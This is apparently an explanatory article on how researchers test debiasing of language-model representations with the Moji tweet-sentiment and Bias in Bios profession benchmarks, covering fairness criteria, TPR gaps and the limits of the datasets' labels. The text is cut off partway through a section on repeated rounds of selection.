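# Testing whether debiasing worked: sentiment and profession classification as fairness benchmarks

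## What it means to test debiasing with a classifier

Debiasing a language model means changing the model or the numbers it computes so that a trait such as gender or race has less influence on later decisions. A language model turns a text into a list of numbers, which other software can use as input, such as a program that sorts job applications or flags abusive posts. Because models learn from text that people wrote, these numbers usually contain information about who wrote a text or whom it describes. Since the late 2010s, researchers have proposed many methods for removing that information. To test a method, they most often train a simple classifier on the altered numbers and compare its mistakes across groups. The two most common tasks are predicting the sentiment of a tweet and predicting the profession of the person in a short online biography. Han, Shen and colleagues (2022) named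 both in *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, where they complained that the field ran nearly all its experiments on a handful of datasets.

### One biography, from text to prediction

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, illustrated the profession task with an invented biography of Nancy Lee, a registered nurse who graduated from Lehigh University in 1998 and has years of experience in weight loss surgery, patient support, education and diabetes. The researchers remove the first sentence, which includes her profession, and use the profession as the correct answer. The classifier has to predict her profession from the rest of the biography.

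A classifier works on numbers, so an encoder first turns each text into a fixed-length list of numbers, called the text's representation, or vector. A simple encoder has one slot for each word in the vocabulary and puts a 1 in the slot for each word that occurs in the text. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, produces several hundred numbers per text, none of which individually has a meaning a person could name.

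The downstream classifier (so called because it comes after the encoder) multiplies these numbers by weights it learned from other biographies to score each of 28 professions, then outputs the highest-scoring one. For Nancy Lee, "surgery" and "diabetes" should raise the scores of medical professions, but "Nancy" and "she" also affect the vector. Most nurses in the data are women and most surgeons are men, so a classifier that gives weight to "she" will be right more often on average, but it will also tend to fail to identify women who are surgeons.

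Gender is the protected attribute here, the trait whose influence the researcher wants to remove. If a vector has one slot per word, the researcher can at least start by deleting the slots for pronouns, but learned vectors have no such slots. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) found in *Null It Out* that gender in a standard set of word vectors was spread over dozens to hundreds of directions, many of which a person would not have thought to look for.

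### The test in five steps

The same paper ran the test in a form that later work has largely kept.

1. Encode the texts. The researcher runs every biography through the encoder and stores the vectors. The encoder is frozen, so nobody trains it any further from this point on.
2. Alter the representations. Using the group label of each training text (woman or man), a debiasing method learns a function that maps each vector to a new one from which gender is harder to recover.
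3. Train a classifier on the altered vectors, with the correct professions as targets. It is usually small, often a plain logistic regression. A classifier left over from the original vectors would be at a disadvantage, because the alteration may have removed numbers that it relied on.
4. Predict the professions of held-out biographies, which played no part in training.
5. Compare the errors for women and men, and set them against the errors of a classifier that had the original vectors.

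The comparison keeps the encoder, texts and type of classifier the same, so a change in the gap between women and men should come from step 2, apart from some noise in training. It also takes little compute, because it doesn't require retraining a language model.

Researchers still use this test. *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure* (2025) predicts professions from a model's last-layer vectors in several languages and compares the predictions for men and women before and after debiasing. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) presents a result on the biographies as the main evidence for its method.

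What a result means depends partly on which labels the debiasing method gets in step 2. Simai and colleagues give their method only the group label and keep the professions for scoring. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) distinguishes this unsupervised setting from a supervised one, in which the method also gets the task label and can protect information useful for that task. A method supervised with profession labels has an advantage on the profession test, so its score is weaker evidence of how it would do on other tasks.

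The tests also differ in whether the encoder was trained on the task. For the biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues used BERT without further training. For the tweets, they first trained a network to predict sentiment, then applied their debiasing method to its hidden layer and retrained only the last layer, so the method worked on vectors already fitted to the task.

The test also needs group labels for its final step, even when the debiasing method doesn't. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, point out that such labels are often missing because of privacy, law or gaps in the data. Their method uses users' descriptions of themselves to learn what to remove, but they still had to label the users to show that it worked.

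### Intrinsic and extrinsic measures

Researchers can measure bias without any task. The best-known method, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), uses the vectors of single words. For instance, it can take a set of career words and a set of family words and compute how much closer each set is, on average, to male words than to female words. The score is high if the career words are closer to the male words and the family words are closer to the female words.

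WEAT is an intrinsic measure. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022) defines an intrinsic measure as a function of only the representations and the group labels. An extrinsic measure also needs a task, and is a function of the texts, the correct answers, the model's outputs and the group labels. By these definitions, a probe is intrinsic, even though it is a classifier trained to guess the protected attribute from the vector. The five-step test is extrinsic because its classifier predicts professions.

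Researchers wanted extrinsic measures because a distance between word vectors doesn't show whether anyone is worse off. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) give the example of a program that filters CVs. If it selects a larger share of the qualified men than of the qualified women, it clearly harms qualified women. It is unclear how anyone is affected when male names merely lie closer to "career" in the vector space. About a third of the papers they reviewed reported only intrinsic measures.

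A low WEAT score clearly cannot replace checking an application's decisions. Researchers debiasing word vectors had assumed for years that intrinsic measures such as WEAT rose and fell with bias in applications. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested this by raising and lowering the bias of word vectors and measuring WEAT and the errors of a finished application each time. Across hundreds of trained models, they found a moderately high correlation in a handful of conditions, and no correlation or a negative one in most. They tested only WEAT, on an older type of word vector, so other intrinsic measures may do better.

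The profession test does measure decisions. With the one-slot-per-word vectors, De-Arteaga and colleagues' classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those the classifier correctly recognised. A recruiter who used such a tool to search for surgeons would start from a pool more male than the profession itself. The evidence of harm is indirect, though, because the biographies came from web pages rather than job applications.

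### Three definitions of equal treatment

Comparing errors by group requires choosing which errors to compare. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced two of the three usual fairness criteria and argued against the third, demographic parity, which was already widely used. Take a classifier that decides only whether a biography belongs to a surgeon. Let $Y=1$ if the person is a surgeon, $\hat{Y}=1$ if the classifier predicts "surgeon", and let $A$ be the group, 0 for men and 1 for women.

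Demographic parity requires the classifier to answer "surgeon" equally often for both groups, whatever the truth:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1)$$

Equal opportunity requires this only among the people who really are surgeons. Both groups must have the same true positive rate:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=1) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=1)$$

Equalised odds adds the same demand for everyone else, so that the false positive rates must match as well:

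$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y), \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

Some invented counts show how the three come apart.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons, classifier answers "surgeon" | 80 | 40 |
| Surgeons, classifier answers "other" | 20 | 10 |
| Others, classifier answers "surgeon" | 20 | 15 |
| Others, classifier answers "other" | 80 | 135 |
| Total | 200 | 200 |

The true positive rate is 80% for both men (80/100) and women (40/50), so equal opportunity holds. The false positive rate is 20% for men (20/100) and 10% for women (15/150), so equalised odds fails. The classifier predicts "surgeon" for 50% of men (100/200) but only 27.5% of women (55/200), which is far from demographic parity.

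These counts illustrate both of Hardt and colleagues' objections to demographic parity. A perfect classifier would predict "surgeon" for 100 men and 50 women, and would fail because the groups contain different numbers of surgeons. The classifier in the table could pass by predicting "surgeon" for 45 more women who are not surgeons. That would bring the total for women to 100 of 200 and raise their false positive rate from 10% to 40%, without identifying any more female surgeons.

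For the biographies, researchers have mostly settled on equal opportunity. As Han and colleagues note, it extends naturally to many classes: each profession in turn plays the part of $Y=1$, with all the others as "not". The difference in true positive rate for profession $y$ is the TPR gap,

$$\mathrm{Gap}_{y} = P(\hat{Y}=y \mid A=1, Y=y) - P(\hat{Y}=y \mid A=0, Y=y),$$

which comes to −16.5 percentage points for the surgeons above. Papers then usually report the root mean square of the 28 gaps as a single score.

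Two papers can report a gender gap on the same data but define it differently, which is easy to overlook. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) and *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) both report a gap on Bias in Bios. The first has 16 chat-style language models choose a profession for each biography and measures how far the spread of predicted professions differs between women and men. This measure is related to demographic parity, and because over 90% of the nurses in the data are women, a model that made no mistakes would still show a gap. The second has a model choose between the right profession and one fixed alternative, and compares accuracy for men and women within each profession, which is similar to equal opportunity. The two gaps therefore measure largely different things. Neither study alters a representation or trains a classifier on one.

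None of the three definitions requires a classifier to be accurate. A classifier that labeled every biography "professor" would have a gap of zero in all 28 professions but would be correct about 30% of the time, the share of professors in the data. A debiasing method that turned every vector into noise could look just as fair. Papers therefore report accuracy alongside the gap.

### What a smaller gap might mean

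When Ravfogel and colleagues applied their method to BERT's vectors, the gap between how often a logistic regression missed women's and men's professions fell by about half. That result is for one classifier on one collection of biographies. Calling the vectors "debiased" suggests much more broadly that they have changed in a way that will hold for other classifiers and other tasks.

The score alone cannot show which reading is right, because all three definitions depend only on the correct answer, the prediction and the group, not on the representation. A vector with no trace of gender can therefore produce the same gap as a vector full of gender information that this particular classifier happened not to use. Hardt and colleagues proved more generally that situations that call for different judgements about fairness can look identical to any test of this type.

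Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on biographies from which they had dropped examples until each profession had as many women as men. This method debiases the training data instead of editing the vectors. It lowered the correlation between a profession's TPR gap and its share of women from 0.76 to 0.32. But when they retrained only the classification layer on top of the same encoder, the correlation rose back to 0.70, because the encoder still contained most of the gender information that the first classifier did not use.

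Ravfogel and colleagues cautioned that making vectors uninformative about gender does not in general amount to equal opportunity or equalised odds, though the two tend to go together, and that there are "no magic guarantees". Han and colleagues, after varying the make-up of the training data, concluded that results on the standard datasets alone do not support general claims about which methods work. A smaller gap for one classifier on one dataset therefore may not show that a debiasing method works more widely.

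## The sentiment test: tweets in two dialects

Each tweet in Moji, the dataset behind the tweet test, is labeled as happy or sad and as African American English (AAE) or Standard American English (SAE). Millions of people in the United States speak AAE, a dialect with its own grammar, pronunciation and vocabulary. Two teams of researchers, working two years apart, computed the labels automatically, without asking the tweeters about their race or having anyone read the tweets to judge their mood.

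### Dialect labels from neighbourhoods

The dialect labels come from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016). The researchers wanted a large sample of AAE because standard language software handled it badly. Twitter profiles contain little information about users, so the researchers used location instead. From 16 billion messages posted in 2013, they took the 90 million with coordinates inside a US census block group, an area of typically 600 to 3,000 people. To get closer to casual conversation, they removed retweets, tweets with links or at least three hashtags, and tweets from accounts with 1,000 or more followers. That left 59.2 million tweets from 2.8 million users.

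For each user $u$ they averaged the census figures over the places the user tweeted from. This gave four shares, $\pi_u$: non-Hispanic white, non-Hispanic black, Hispanic and Asian. They then fitted a model in which each of the four groups has its own distribution over words and each message has its own mix of groups. The fitting procedure goes through the words again and again, reassigning each word $w$ in message $m$ to group $k$ with probability proportional to

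$$\frac{N_{wk} + \beta/V}{N_k + \beta} \times \frac{N_{mk} + \alpha\,\pi_{uk}}{N_m + \alpha}$$

$N_{wk}$ is the number of times the word currently belongs to group $k$ across all tweets, $N_k$ is the number of all words in group $k$, and $N_{mk}$ and $N_m$ are the matching counts within the message. $V$ is the vocabulary size and $\beta$ is a smoothing constant. The first factor is large if the word is typical of the group. The second is large if the rest of the message, or the neighbourhood, is associated with the group.

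The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of the neighbourhood. Blodgett and colleagues chose 10, so the census figures in effect count for as much as ten words, while the average tweet had about nine. The label therefore depends roughly equally on where someone tweets from and on the words in the tweet. A tweet in standard English from a mostly black neighbourhood can be labelled as not AAE.

To check the result, the researchers looked for features that linguists had already described. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, 30 were at least as likely under the model's African American word distribution as under the other three. "Sholl", for "sure", was about 1,800 times as likely. The habitual "be", as in "I be tripping", was about 12 times as frequent among users the model aligned with AAE as among those it aligned with white neighbourhoods. These results show that the model found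 a real dialect in the collection as a whole, but they are weaker evidence that any single tweet has the right label.

### Mood labels from emoji

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, turned these tweets into a test. They were interested in decisions about credit, insurance and hiring, but knew of no public dataset of texts labeled with both the decision and the writer's demographics, so they used sentiment as a harmless substitute. They listed positive and negative emoji, along with emoticons such as :) and :(, and collected tweets that contained only one kind. They labeled each tweet by its emoji or emoticons, then deleted them so that the classifier had to work from the words.

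They kept only tweets labeled AAE or SAE with more than 80% confidence, and treated the two dialects as proxies for black and white authors. Cleaning left 166,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for development, half of them happy and half of them AAE.

### The controlled skew

Perfectly balanced data is unusual. Elazar and Goldberg gave the example of a collection of CVs with equal numbers of managers and non-managers, in which women are scarce among the managers because of existing social biases. A classifier trained on it can learn to favour men. To imitate this, they left the totals for sentiment and dialect at 50/50 and changed only how often the two occur together. At a skew of 0.8, the training set looks like this:

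| | AAE | SAE | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Sad | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Total | 50% | 50% | 100% |

This became the standard version of Moji. Han and colleagues describe it as 100,000 training tweets in these proportions, plus 8,000 for development and 8,000 for testing. The development and test sets are balanced, so the test set has 2,000 tweets for each of the four combinations.

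Elazar and Goldberg mostly trained their own encoder from scratch, but later work has mostly used DeepMoji, a network trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict which of 64 emoji best fits a text. DeepMoji is well suited to the task because the sentiment labels are also emoji. Its vectors also encode dialect. Elazar and Goldberg's probe recovered the AAE or SAE label from them 84.7% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

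Researchers usually keep DeepMoji frozen, which makes the experiment cleaner because skew in the training data can then affect only the layers trained on top. When Elazar and Goldberg trained an encoder on the sentiment task, moving from balanced to skewed data raised the probe's accuracy on dialect from 64.5% to 73.5%, so the skew had changed the encoder's vectors.

### What the skew does to an untreated classifier

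For a classifier trained on the skewed set, dialect is almost as useful a clue as signs of mood. A classifier that ignored mood, predicted dialect from DeepMoji's vectors with 84.7% accuracy, and labeled AAE tweets "happy" and SAE tweets "sad" would be right on about 71% of the skewed tweets (0.847 × 0.8 + 0.153 × 0.2). A classifier trained without skew, which has to rely on signs of mood, gets about 75%.

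Combining the two clues works even better, but it also causes the errors. Suppose a tweet's words alone make "happy" 40% likely (odds of 2 to 3). In the skewed set, AAE multiplies the odds of "happy" by four and SAE divides them by four. If the two clues are otherwise independent, the same evidence about mood gives a 73% chance of "happy" for an AAE tweet and a 14% chance for an SAE tweet. The errors therefore fall mainly on sad AAE tweets and happy SAE tweets.

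Akbari et al. and Ravfogel et al. both measured an untreated classifier on DeepMoji vectors at four levels of skew. The first column gives the share of AAE among happy tweets, which equals the share of SAE among sad ones.

| Skew | Accuracy (Akbari) | RMS gap (Akbari) | Difference in "happy" answers (Akbari) | Accuracy (Ravfogel) | TPR gap (Ravfogel) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 0.136 | 0.108 | 76% | 0.19 |
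| 60% | 75.6% | 0.241 | 0.227 | 78% | 0.29 |
| 70% | 74.2% | 0.321 | 0.311 | 81% | 0.38 |
| 80% | 72.4% | 0.382 | 0.375 | 84% | 0.45 |

The gap nearly triples in the first set of results and more than doubles in the second. Han and colleagues' untreated classifier, at 80%, had a gap of 0.392 and an accuracy of 72.5%, very close to Akbari and colleagues' figures.

The two accuracy columns move in opposite directions, probably because Ravfogel and colleagues tested on tweets with the same skew as the training set, where using dialect raises accuracy. If $s$ is the skew, accuracy on a skewed test set exceeds accuracy on a balanced one by roughly $(s - 0.5)$ times the gap. At 80% skew, that is 0.3 × 0.45, or 13.5 percentage points. Subtracting this from 84% gives 70.5%, close to the 72.4% in the other column. In the other rows, the same correction brings the two columns to within about a point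 of each other.

Accuracy depends on the mix of dialects and sentiments in the test set, so figures from different Moji papers are only comparable if their test sets have the same mix. The gap doesn't depend on the mix, because it compares AAE and SAE tweets within each sentiment. The mix also matters when judging how much debiasing reduces accuracy, since on a skewed test set some of the drop occurs only because the model can no longer use dialect to guess sentiment.

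### Why a gap remains without skew

At 50%, dialect carries no information about the label, but the gap is still 0.136. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, found a gap of 0.150 on a balanced version of the tweets.

Two different things can produce a gap, and the published figures are enough to separate them. Let $g_h$ and $g_s$ be the TPR gaps (AAE minus SAE) for happy and sad tweets. On a balanced test set, $d = (g_h - g_s)/2$ is how much more often the classifier answers "happy" for AAE than for SAE, and $m = (g_h + g_s)/2$ is how much more accurate it is on AAE. The RMS gap combines them:

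$$\text{RMS gap}^2 = \frac{g_h^2 + g_s^2}{2} = d^2 + m^2$$

In the table, $d$ is the difference in "happy" answers between the two dialects. With no skew, it is 10.8 points, which leaves about 8 points for $m$. At 80% skew, $d$ rises to 37.5 points, but $m$ is about 7. Saillenfest and Lemberger's results imply a split close to the one with no skew, with $d$ at 13 and $m$ at 8. So the classifier is better at classifying one dialect than the other by 7 or 8 points whatever the training mix, and the skew almost entirely affects how differently it answers for the two dialects.

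That tendency already exists at 50%, and it favors "happy" for AAE. Han and colleagues found that an untreated classifier was fairer when AAE made up 40% of the happy tweets than when it made up 50%, which makes sense if a small skew the other way cancels some of the tendency. DeepMoji is a plausible source, because it was trained to predict emoji, and Elazar and Goldberg point out that the use of some emoji is highly correlated with the author's demographic group. Such training could lead the network to mix dialect with mood. The encoder learned from 1.2 billion tweets before the classifier was trained, and balancing the classifier's own 100,000 training tweets cannot undo that.

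The difference in accuracy may simply reflect tweet length. Blodgett and colleagues' tweets averaged 9.4 words overall, but 8.6 words where the AAE probability was 80–90% and 7.1 where it was 90–100%. Elazar and Goldberg's confidence threshold selects tweets from this range, and a shorter tweet gives less evidence of mood. This is only a guess, since the published scores don't show which dialect the classifier labels more accurately.

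### What an artificial skew is good for

The design's main advantage is that it supports a causal claim. Between the 50% and 80% rows, the researcher changes how sentiment is paired with dialect but keeps the same encoder, type of classifier and overall share of each label. The change in pairing therefore causes the gap to grow from 0.136 to 0.382. About two thirds of the gap at 80% comes from bias the researcher added, so a debiasing method can be judged against a known amount of bias.

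Naturally occurring data rarely allows this. Professions in the biographies can differ at once in their share of women, their size and the way people write about them, so it is hard to tell which difference produced a given gap.

The four-to-one imbalance is strong but not absurd, since men outnumber women by even more among the surgeons in the biographies. The link between sentiment and dialect is artificial, though. Elazar and Goldberg chose sentiment partly because it has no inherent correlation with race, and nothing suggests that happy tweets anywhere are 80% AAE.

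Balancing the test set also affects the results, because it removes the association between dialect and sentiment found in the training data. A classifier that stops using dialect can then become both fairer and more accurate, as happened with all eight debiasing methods that Han and colleagues tried. Where the association persists in actual use, as it probably would with the CVs, fairness and accuracy would conflict more.

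### What the labels measure

Many papers call the protected attribute in Moji "race". Blodgett and colleagues were more careful. They said that reading the census averages as the probability of a user's race would take strong assumptions, and preferred to call them "a rough proxy" for the author and the neighbourhood. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017) stresses that not all African Americans speak AAE and not all speakers of AAE are African American. It adds that black, Hispanic and younger people were markedly over-represented on early Twitter, so an area's residents may differ from the people who tweeted there.

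A black author who writes in standard English tends to get an SAE label or be excluded by the 80% threshold, so Moji cannot show whether a classifier treats that person fairly. A good score is evidence about how the classifier treats tweets with fairly pronounced dialect, because the threshold removes the ambiguous cases.

The test is also somewhat circular, because the race labels come partly from the same words as the classifier's vectors. Elazar and Goldberg called this an extreme case, in which the language strongly predicts the protected attribute. A network they trained to predict race from the tweets was 83.9% accurate, while similar networks reached 67.7% for gender and 64.8% for age on another set of tweets, whose labels came from users' LinkedIn profiles. Removing race from Moji is probably harder than removing an attribute that is less predictable from text.

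The sentiment labels are noisy. When Elazar and Goldberg read through their classifier's mistakes, they found that many of the tweets were ambiguous. For example, the classifier classified "I can't take Amanda seriously" as negative, but the tweet was labeled positive because of its emoji. A person who couldn't see the emoji might make the same mistake.

Noise that affects both dialects equally mostly lowers accuracy, but unequal noise can also create a gap by itself. If 10% of the AAE tweets with a happy emoji were really sarcastic, but only 5% of the SAE ones, a classifier that judged every author's mood perfectly would have true positive rates of 90% and 95%, and would look biased by 5 points. Since emoji habits differ between groups, some of the gap at 50% could come from unequal noise. Checking this would require people who know both dialects to label a sample by hand.

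The skew also leaves out the harm that first drew attention to these tweets. Blodgett and colleagues worried that sentiment software would misjudge or miss the opinions of dialect speakers. They found that a popular language identification tool classified 13.2% of the AAE tweets as not English, against 7.6% of the white-aligned ones. They read 300 tweets that this tool or Twitter's own had classified as not English, and only three were clearly in another language. Lower accuracy on one dialect is closer to the 7 or 8 points of $m$ than to the much larger effect that the skew adds, so a method could score well on Moji mainly by removing the skew's effect.

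### Moji and the DIAL datasets

Elazar and Goldberg used "DIAL" as a name for Blodgett and colleagues' whole collection. Later papers use it for various smaller datasets drawn from it. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) already lists a DIAL dataset with race as the protected attribute and sentiment as the task. The versions in recent use differ in size, balance and task:

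| Dataset | Task | Composition |
|---|---|---|
| Moji (Han and colleagues) | Happy or sad | 116,000 tweets; training set skewed at 80%, test set balanced |
| DIAL (Saillenfest and Lemberger) | Happy or sad | 176,000 tweets; balanced for sentiment and dialect |
| DIAL-Sentiment (Akbari and colleagues) | Happy or sad | 54.6% happy, 36.9% AAE |
| DIAL-Mention (Akbari and colleagues) | Mentions another user or not | 50% each for task and dialect |

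The three sentiment datasets have the same origin and the same kinds of label, and very likely share many tweets. Saillenfest and Lemberger's total of 176,000 is exactly the sum of Elazar and Goldberg's 166,000 and 10,000, which suggests the same tweets in a new split. However, scores on different datasets are not directly comparable. A gap before debiasing of 0.15 on the balanced DIAL and one of 0.39 on Moji can both be correct. The baseline for a probe also differs, because always guessing SAE is right 50% of the time on balanced data but 63% of the time on DIAL-Sentiment. A probe that scores 63% on DIAL-Sentiment therefore does no better than always guessing SAE.

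Saillenfest and Lemberger also used vectors from a DeepMoji encoder further trained on sentiment. Akbari and colleagues used frozen DeepMoji vectors for their skew experiment but BERT and other language models elsewhere, so even the results within their paper do not all come from the same representations.

Elazar and Goldberg devised another task, DIAL-Mention, alongside the sentiment one. They found tweets that address another user with an @ sign and deleted the mention, so the classifier has to predict whether a tweet contained one. These labels are less open to dispute than emoji, because a tweet either contained a mention or did not. Akbari and colleagues measured a gap of 0.21 on this task before debiasing, larger than the sentiment gap without skew, although nobody had added any bias. Success on both tasks is better evidence than success on one, but their dialect labels come from the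 same model of the same 2013 tweets, so any fault in those labels affects both.

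## The profession test: online biographies

The profession test uses the link between gender and profession already present in the data, unlike the tweet test, where the researcher sets how strongly dialect and sentiment are linked. De-Arteaga and colleagues built Bias in Bios to find out whether software that infers people's occupations works equally well for men and women, and whether deleting names and pronouns is enough to make it do so.

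### Collecting the biographies

The texts come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The researchers looked for lines that begin with two capitalised words, which are usually a name, followed by "is a" or "is an" and a job title from the US government's classification of occupations. They kept the 28 most frequent occupations and merged some titles, so that an economics professor counts as a professor. They then searched sixteen snapshots of the web from 2014 to 2018 and removed duplicate biographies, defined as those with the same name and occupation. That left 397,340 biographies. The largest group is professors, with 118,400, and the smallest is rappers, with 1,406. The median length is 72 words.

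The first sentence of each biography always contains the job title, so the profession can be labeled without anyone having to read the texts. The researchers cut this sentence before the test. The gender label comes from the pronouns, since people usually write such biographies in the third person. The researchers used 65% of the biographies for training, 10% for validation and 25% for testing, and split each profession in these proportions so that even small professions appear in all three parts.

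The study compared three representations of each biography. The simplest has one slot per word in the vocabulary, and the second averages ready-made vectors for the words in the biography. A logistic regression predicts the profession from either of these. The third comes from a recurrent neural network, which reads the word vectors in order, forwards and backwards, and learns how much weight to give each word. The network learns its representation while learning to predict professions, so its encoder is not frozen.

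Each representation had two versions, one from the full text and one from a "scrubbed" text. Scrubbing deletes the person's first name and the words he, she, her, his, him, hers, himself, herself, mr, mrs and ms.

### The gap follows the share of women

For each profession, De-Arteaga and colleagues computed the TPR gap (women's true positive rate minus men's) and compared it with the share of women in that profession. The two were closely correlated for all three representations, and scrubbing weakened the correlation only moderately.

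| Representation | Correlation, full text | Correlation, scrubbed | Predictions changed by swapping gender words |
|---|---|---|---|
| One slot per word | 0.85 | 0.74 | 5.5% |
| Averaged word vectors | 0.86 | 0.71 | 12.2% |
| Recurrent network | 0.82 | 0.74 | 4.6% |

The classifiers tend to miss women in mostly male professions and men in mostly female ones. Ravfogel and colleagues later found the same pattern before debiasing, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.90, including with frozen BERT vectors, so it does not depend on the original study's encoders.

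Two studies found higher overall accuracy for women than for men, so the bias is not against women in general. In *Gender Bias in Multilingual Embeddings and Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2020), a similar network trained on scrubbed English biographies classified 84.7% of the women and 80.7% of the men correctly. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports the same tendency in Llama-3.1, a language model that was asked for the profession. Its accuracy was 76.4% for women and 69.2% for men on a reduced version of the dataset. Women may do better overall because more of them are in professions that are easy to recognise, such as nursing. Overall accuracy by gender therefore hides bias within professions, and men and women need to be compared within each profession.

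### Swapping the gender words

De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether the pronouns cause the errors by removing first names from the test biographies, swapping the pronouns ("he" became "she", "her" became "his" and so on), and running the same classifiers again. The correlation across 28 professions couldn't show this, since men's and women's biographies may differ in other ways. Between 4.6% and 12.2% of the predictions changed, or roughly 4,600 to 12,100 of the 99,335 test biographies. Some of these changes may come from removing the names rather than swapping the pronouns.

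The researchers also looked at which mistakes the swap corrected. Of the female rappers whom the one-slot-per-word classifier recognised only after the swap, it had originally labelled 14.7% as models. For female pastors the most common such error was "teacher" (8.5%), and for female surgeons it was "professor" (4.8%), with another 3.8% labelled as physicians. Among men, the largest figure was for paralegals labelled as attorneys (7.1%), followed by interior designers labelled as architects (4.7%).

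The paper lists ten such pairs, five for each gender. In all ten, the wrong answer is the profession with the larger share of the person's own gender, based on the shares of women that Han and colleagues give for each profession. One would expect this from a classifier that uses gender to choose between professions with similar vocabulary.

De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the experiment shows only what the classifier would predict if the same biography used the other gender's words. Other parts of the biography might also be different if the person were of the other gender, so the experiment can't show what the classifier would predict in that case.

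### What scrubbing leaves behind

Scrubbing made the gaps smaller and left accuracy roughly unchanged, which counts in its favour because it means the deleted words added little to accuracy. But large gaps remained in some professions.

A remaining gap larger than chance would explain is evidence that the scrubbed biographies still differ by gender. If men's and women's scrubbed biographies within a profession had the same distribution, any classifier that reads only those texts would recognise men and women at the same rate, apart from chance variation in the sample.

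De-Arteaga and colleagues also tested this directly by training classifiers to predict gender from scrubbed biographies. Profession alone reveals a lot about gender. According to *TaCo* (2023), guessing gender from profession would be right at least 62% of the time. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore drew equal numbers of men and women from each profession, so that guessing this way would be right only 50% of the time. The bag-of-words classifier reached 65.5% accuracy and the recurrent network 68.2%.

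The paper describes 21 professions with at least 1,000 training biographies of each gender, but only 15 meet that condition in the training set that Han and colleagues later describe. Including 21 professions would require a cutoff of about 390. This discrepancy probably doesn't affect the main finding, since both classifiers were well above 50%, but anyone repeating the experiment would have to use a lower cutoff or fewer professions.

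To find which words take the place of the pronouns, the researchers looked at the weights the gender network gave to each word. "Women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female" had the highest total weights. The researchers then compared a profession network trained on full texts with one trained on scrubbed texts. The scrubbed-text network gave more weight to "women" in every profession, which suggests that it used the word as a substitute for the missing pronouns. It did so even in professions with almost no gap, so a classifier can use gender information without producing a gap.

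Scrubbing only the training data may not stop a system from using the removed words when they appear in later texts. When the network trained on scrubbed biographies received full ones, it gave "she" much more weight than the network that had seen the word in training. This was possible because the ready-made word vectors place "she" close to other words associated with women.

Deleting more words is not a practical solution. De-Arteaga and colleagues plotted every word's correlation with gender and concluded that there were too many correlated words to delete them all. They compared scrubbing to the curtain at a blind orchestra audition, which doesn't hide the sound of the candidates' shoes.

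They suggest that the remaining differences may arise because men and women describe themselves differently or have different specialisations within the same profession. The distinction matters for debiasing because information about specialisation can be accurate. If female surgeons more often worked in a specialisation that is rare in the data, for instance, a classifier might fail to identify them as surgeons because of their field, and removing information about their specialisation would also remove something true about their work. The study cannot separate the two explanations, partly because nobody knows who wrote the biographies.

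### From a gap to a compounded imbalance

Women make up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6% of those the one-slot-per-word classifier correctly recognises, because it recognises 54.5% of the female surgeons and 71% of the male ones. Out of 10,000 surgeons in the same proportions as the test data, 1,460 would be women and 8,540 men. The classifier would recognise about 796 of the women and 6,063 of the men, so women would be 796 of the 6,859 recognised, or 11.6%.

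The same calculation works for any profession. Let $\pi$ be the share of women in it. By Bayes' theorem, the ratio of women to men among those the classifier correctly recognises is

$$\frac{P(\text{woman} \mid \text{recognised})}{P(\text{man} \mid \text{recognised})} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{\mathrm{TPR}_{\text{women}}}{\mathrm{TPR}_{\text{men}}}$$

The first factor is the ratio in the profession itself, here 0.146/0.854, or 0.171. The second is 0.545/0.71, or 0.768. Their product is 0.131, which again corresponds to a share of 11.6%.

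De-Arteaga and colleagues' theorem follows directly. If a group makes up less than half of a profession and has the lower true positive rate, the second factor is below 1, so the group's share among the recognised is smaller than its share in the profession. They call this compounding the imbalance. The inequality also holds for a majority with the lower rate, but its smaller share would bring the profession closer to balance, so the minority condition is needed only to call the effect "compounding".

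The formula also shows that how much the imbalance grows depends on the ratio of the two TPRs, so the same gap can have different effects. Rates of 54.5% for women and 71% for men multiply the ratio of women to men by 0.77. Rates of 78.5% and 95% have the same gap of 16.5 points but multiply the ratio by 0.83.

The theorem covers only people the classifier labels correctly. A recruiter who searched for surgeons would also see people wrongly labelled as surgeons. If the classifier treats male pronouns as evidence for "surgeon", these people are probably disproportionately men, and women would make up less than 11.6% of the list.

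De-Arteaga and colleagues connect this result to an argument in political philosophy that people have a moral duty not to act on a past injustice in a way that makes it worse for the victims. The argument applies only if injustice caused the original imbalance. The theorem shows that the imbalance grows but doesn't address its cause, which is a historical question.

### Ten rounds of selection

The effect could build up if one classifier's choices became the next one's candidates. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated this using the recurrent network's results. They first fitted a straight line that predicts the TPR gap from a group's share of the profession:

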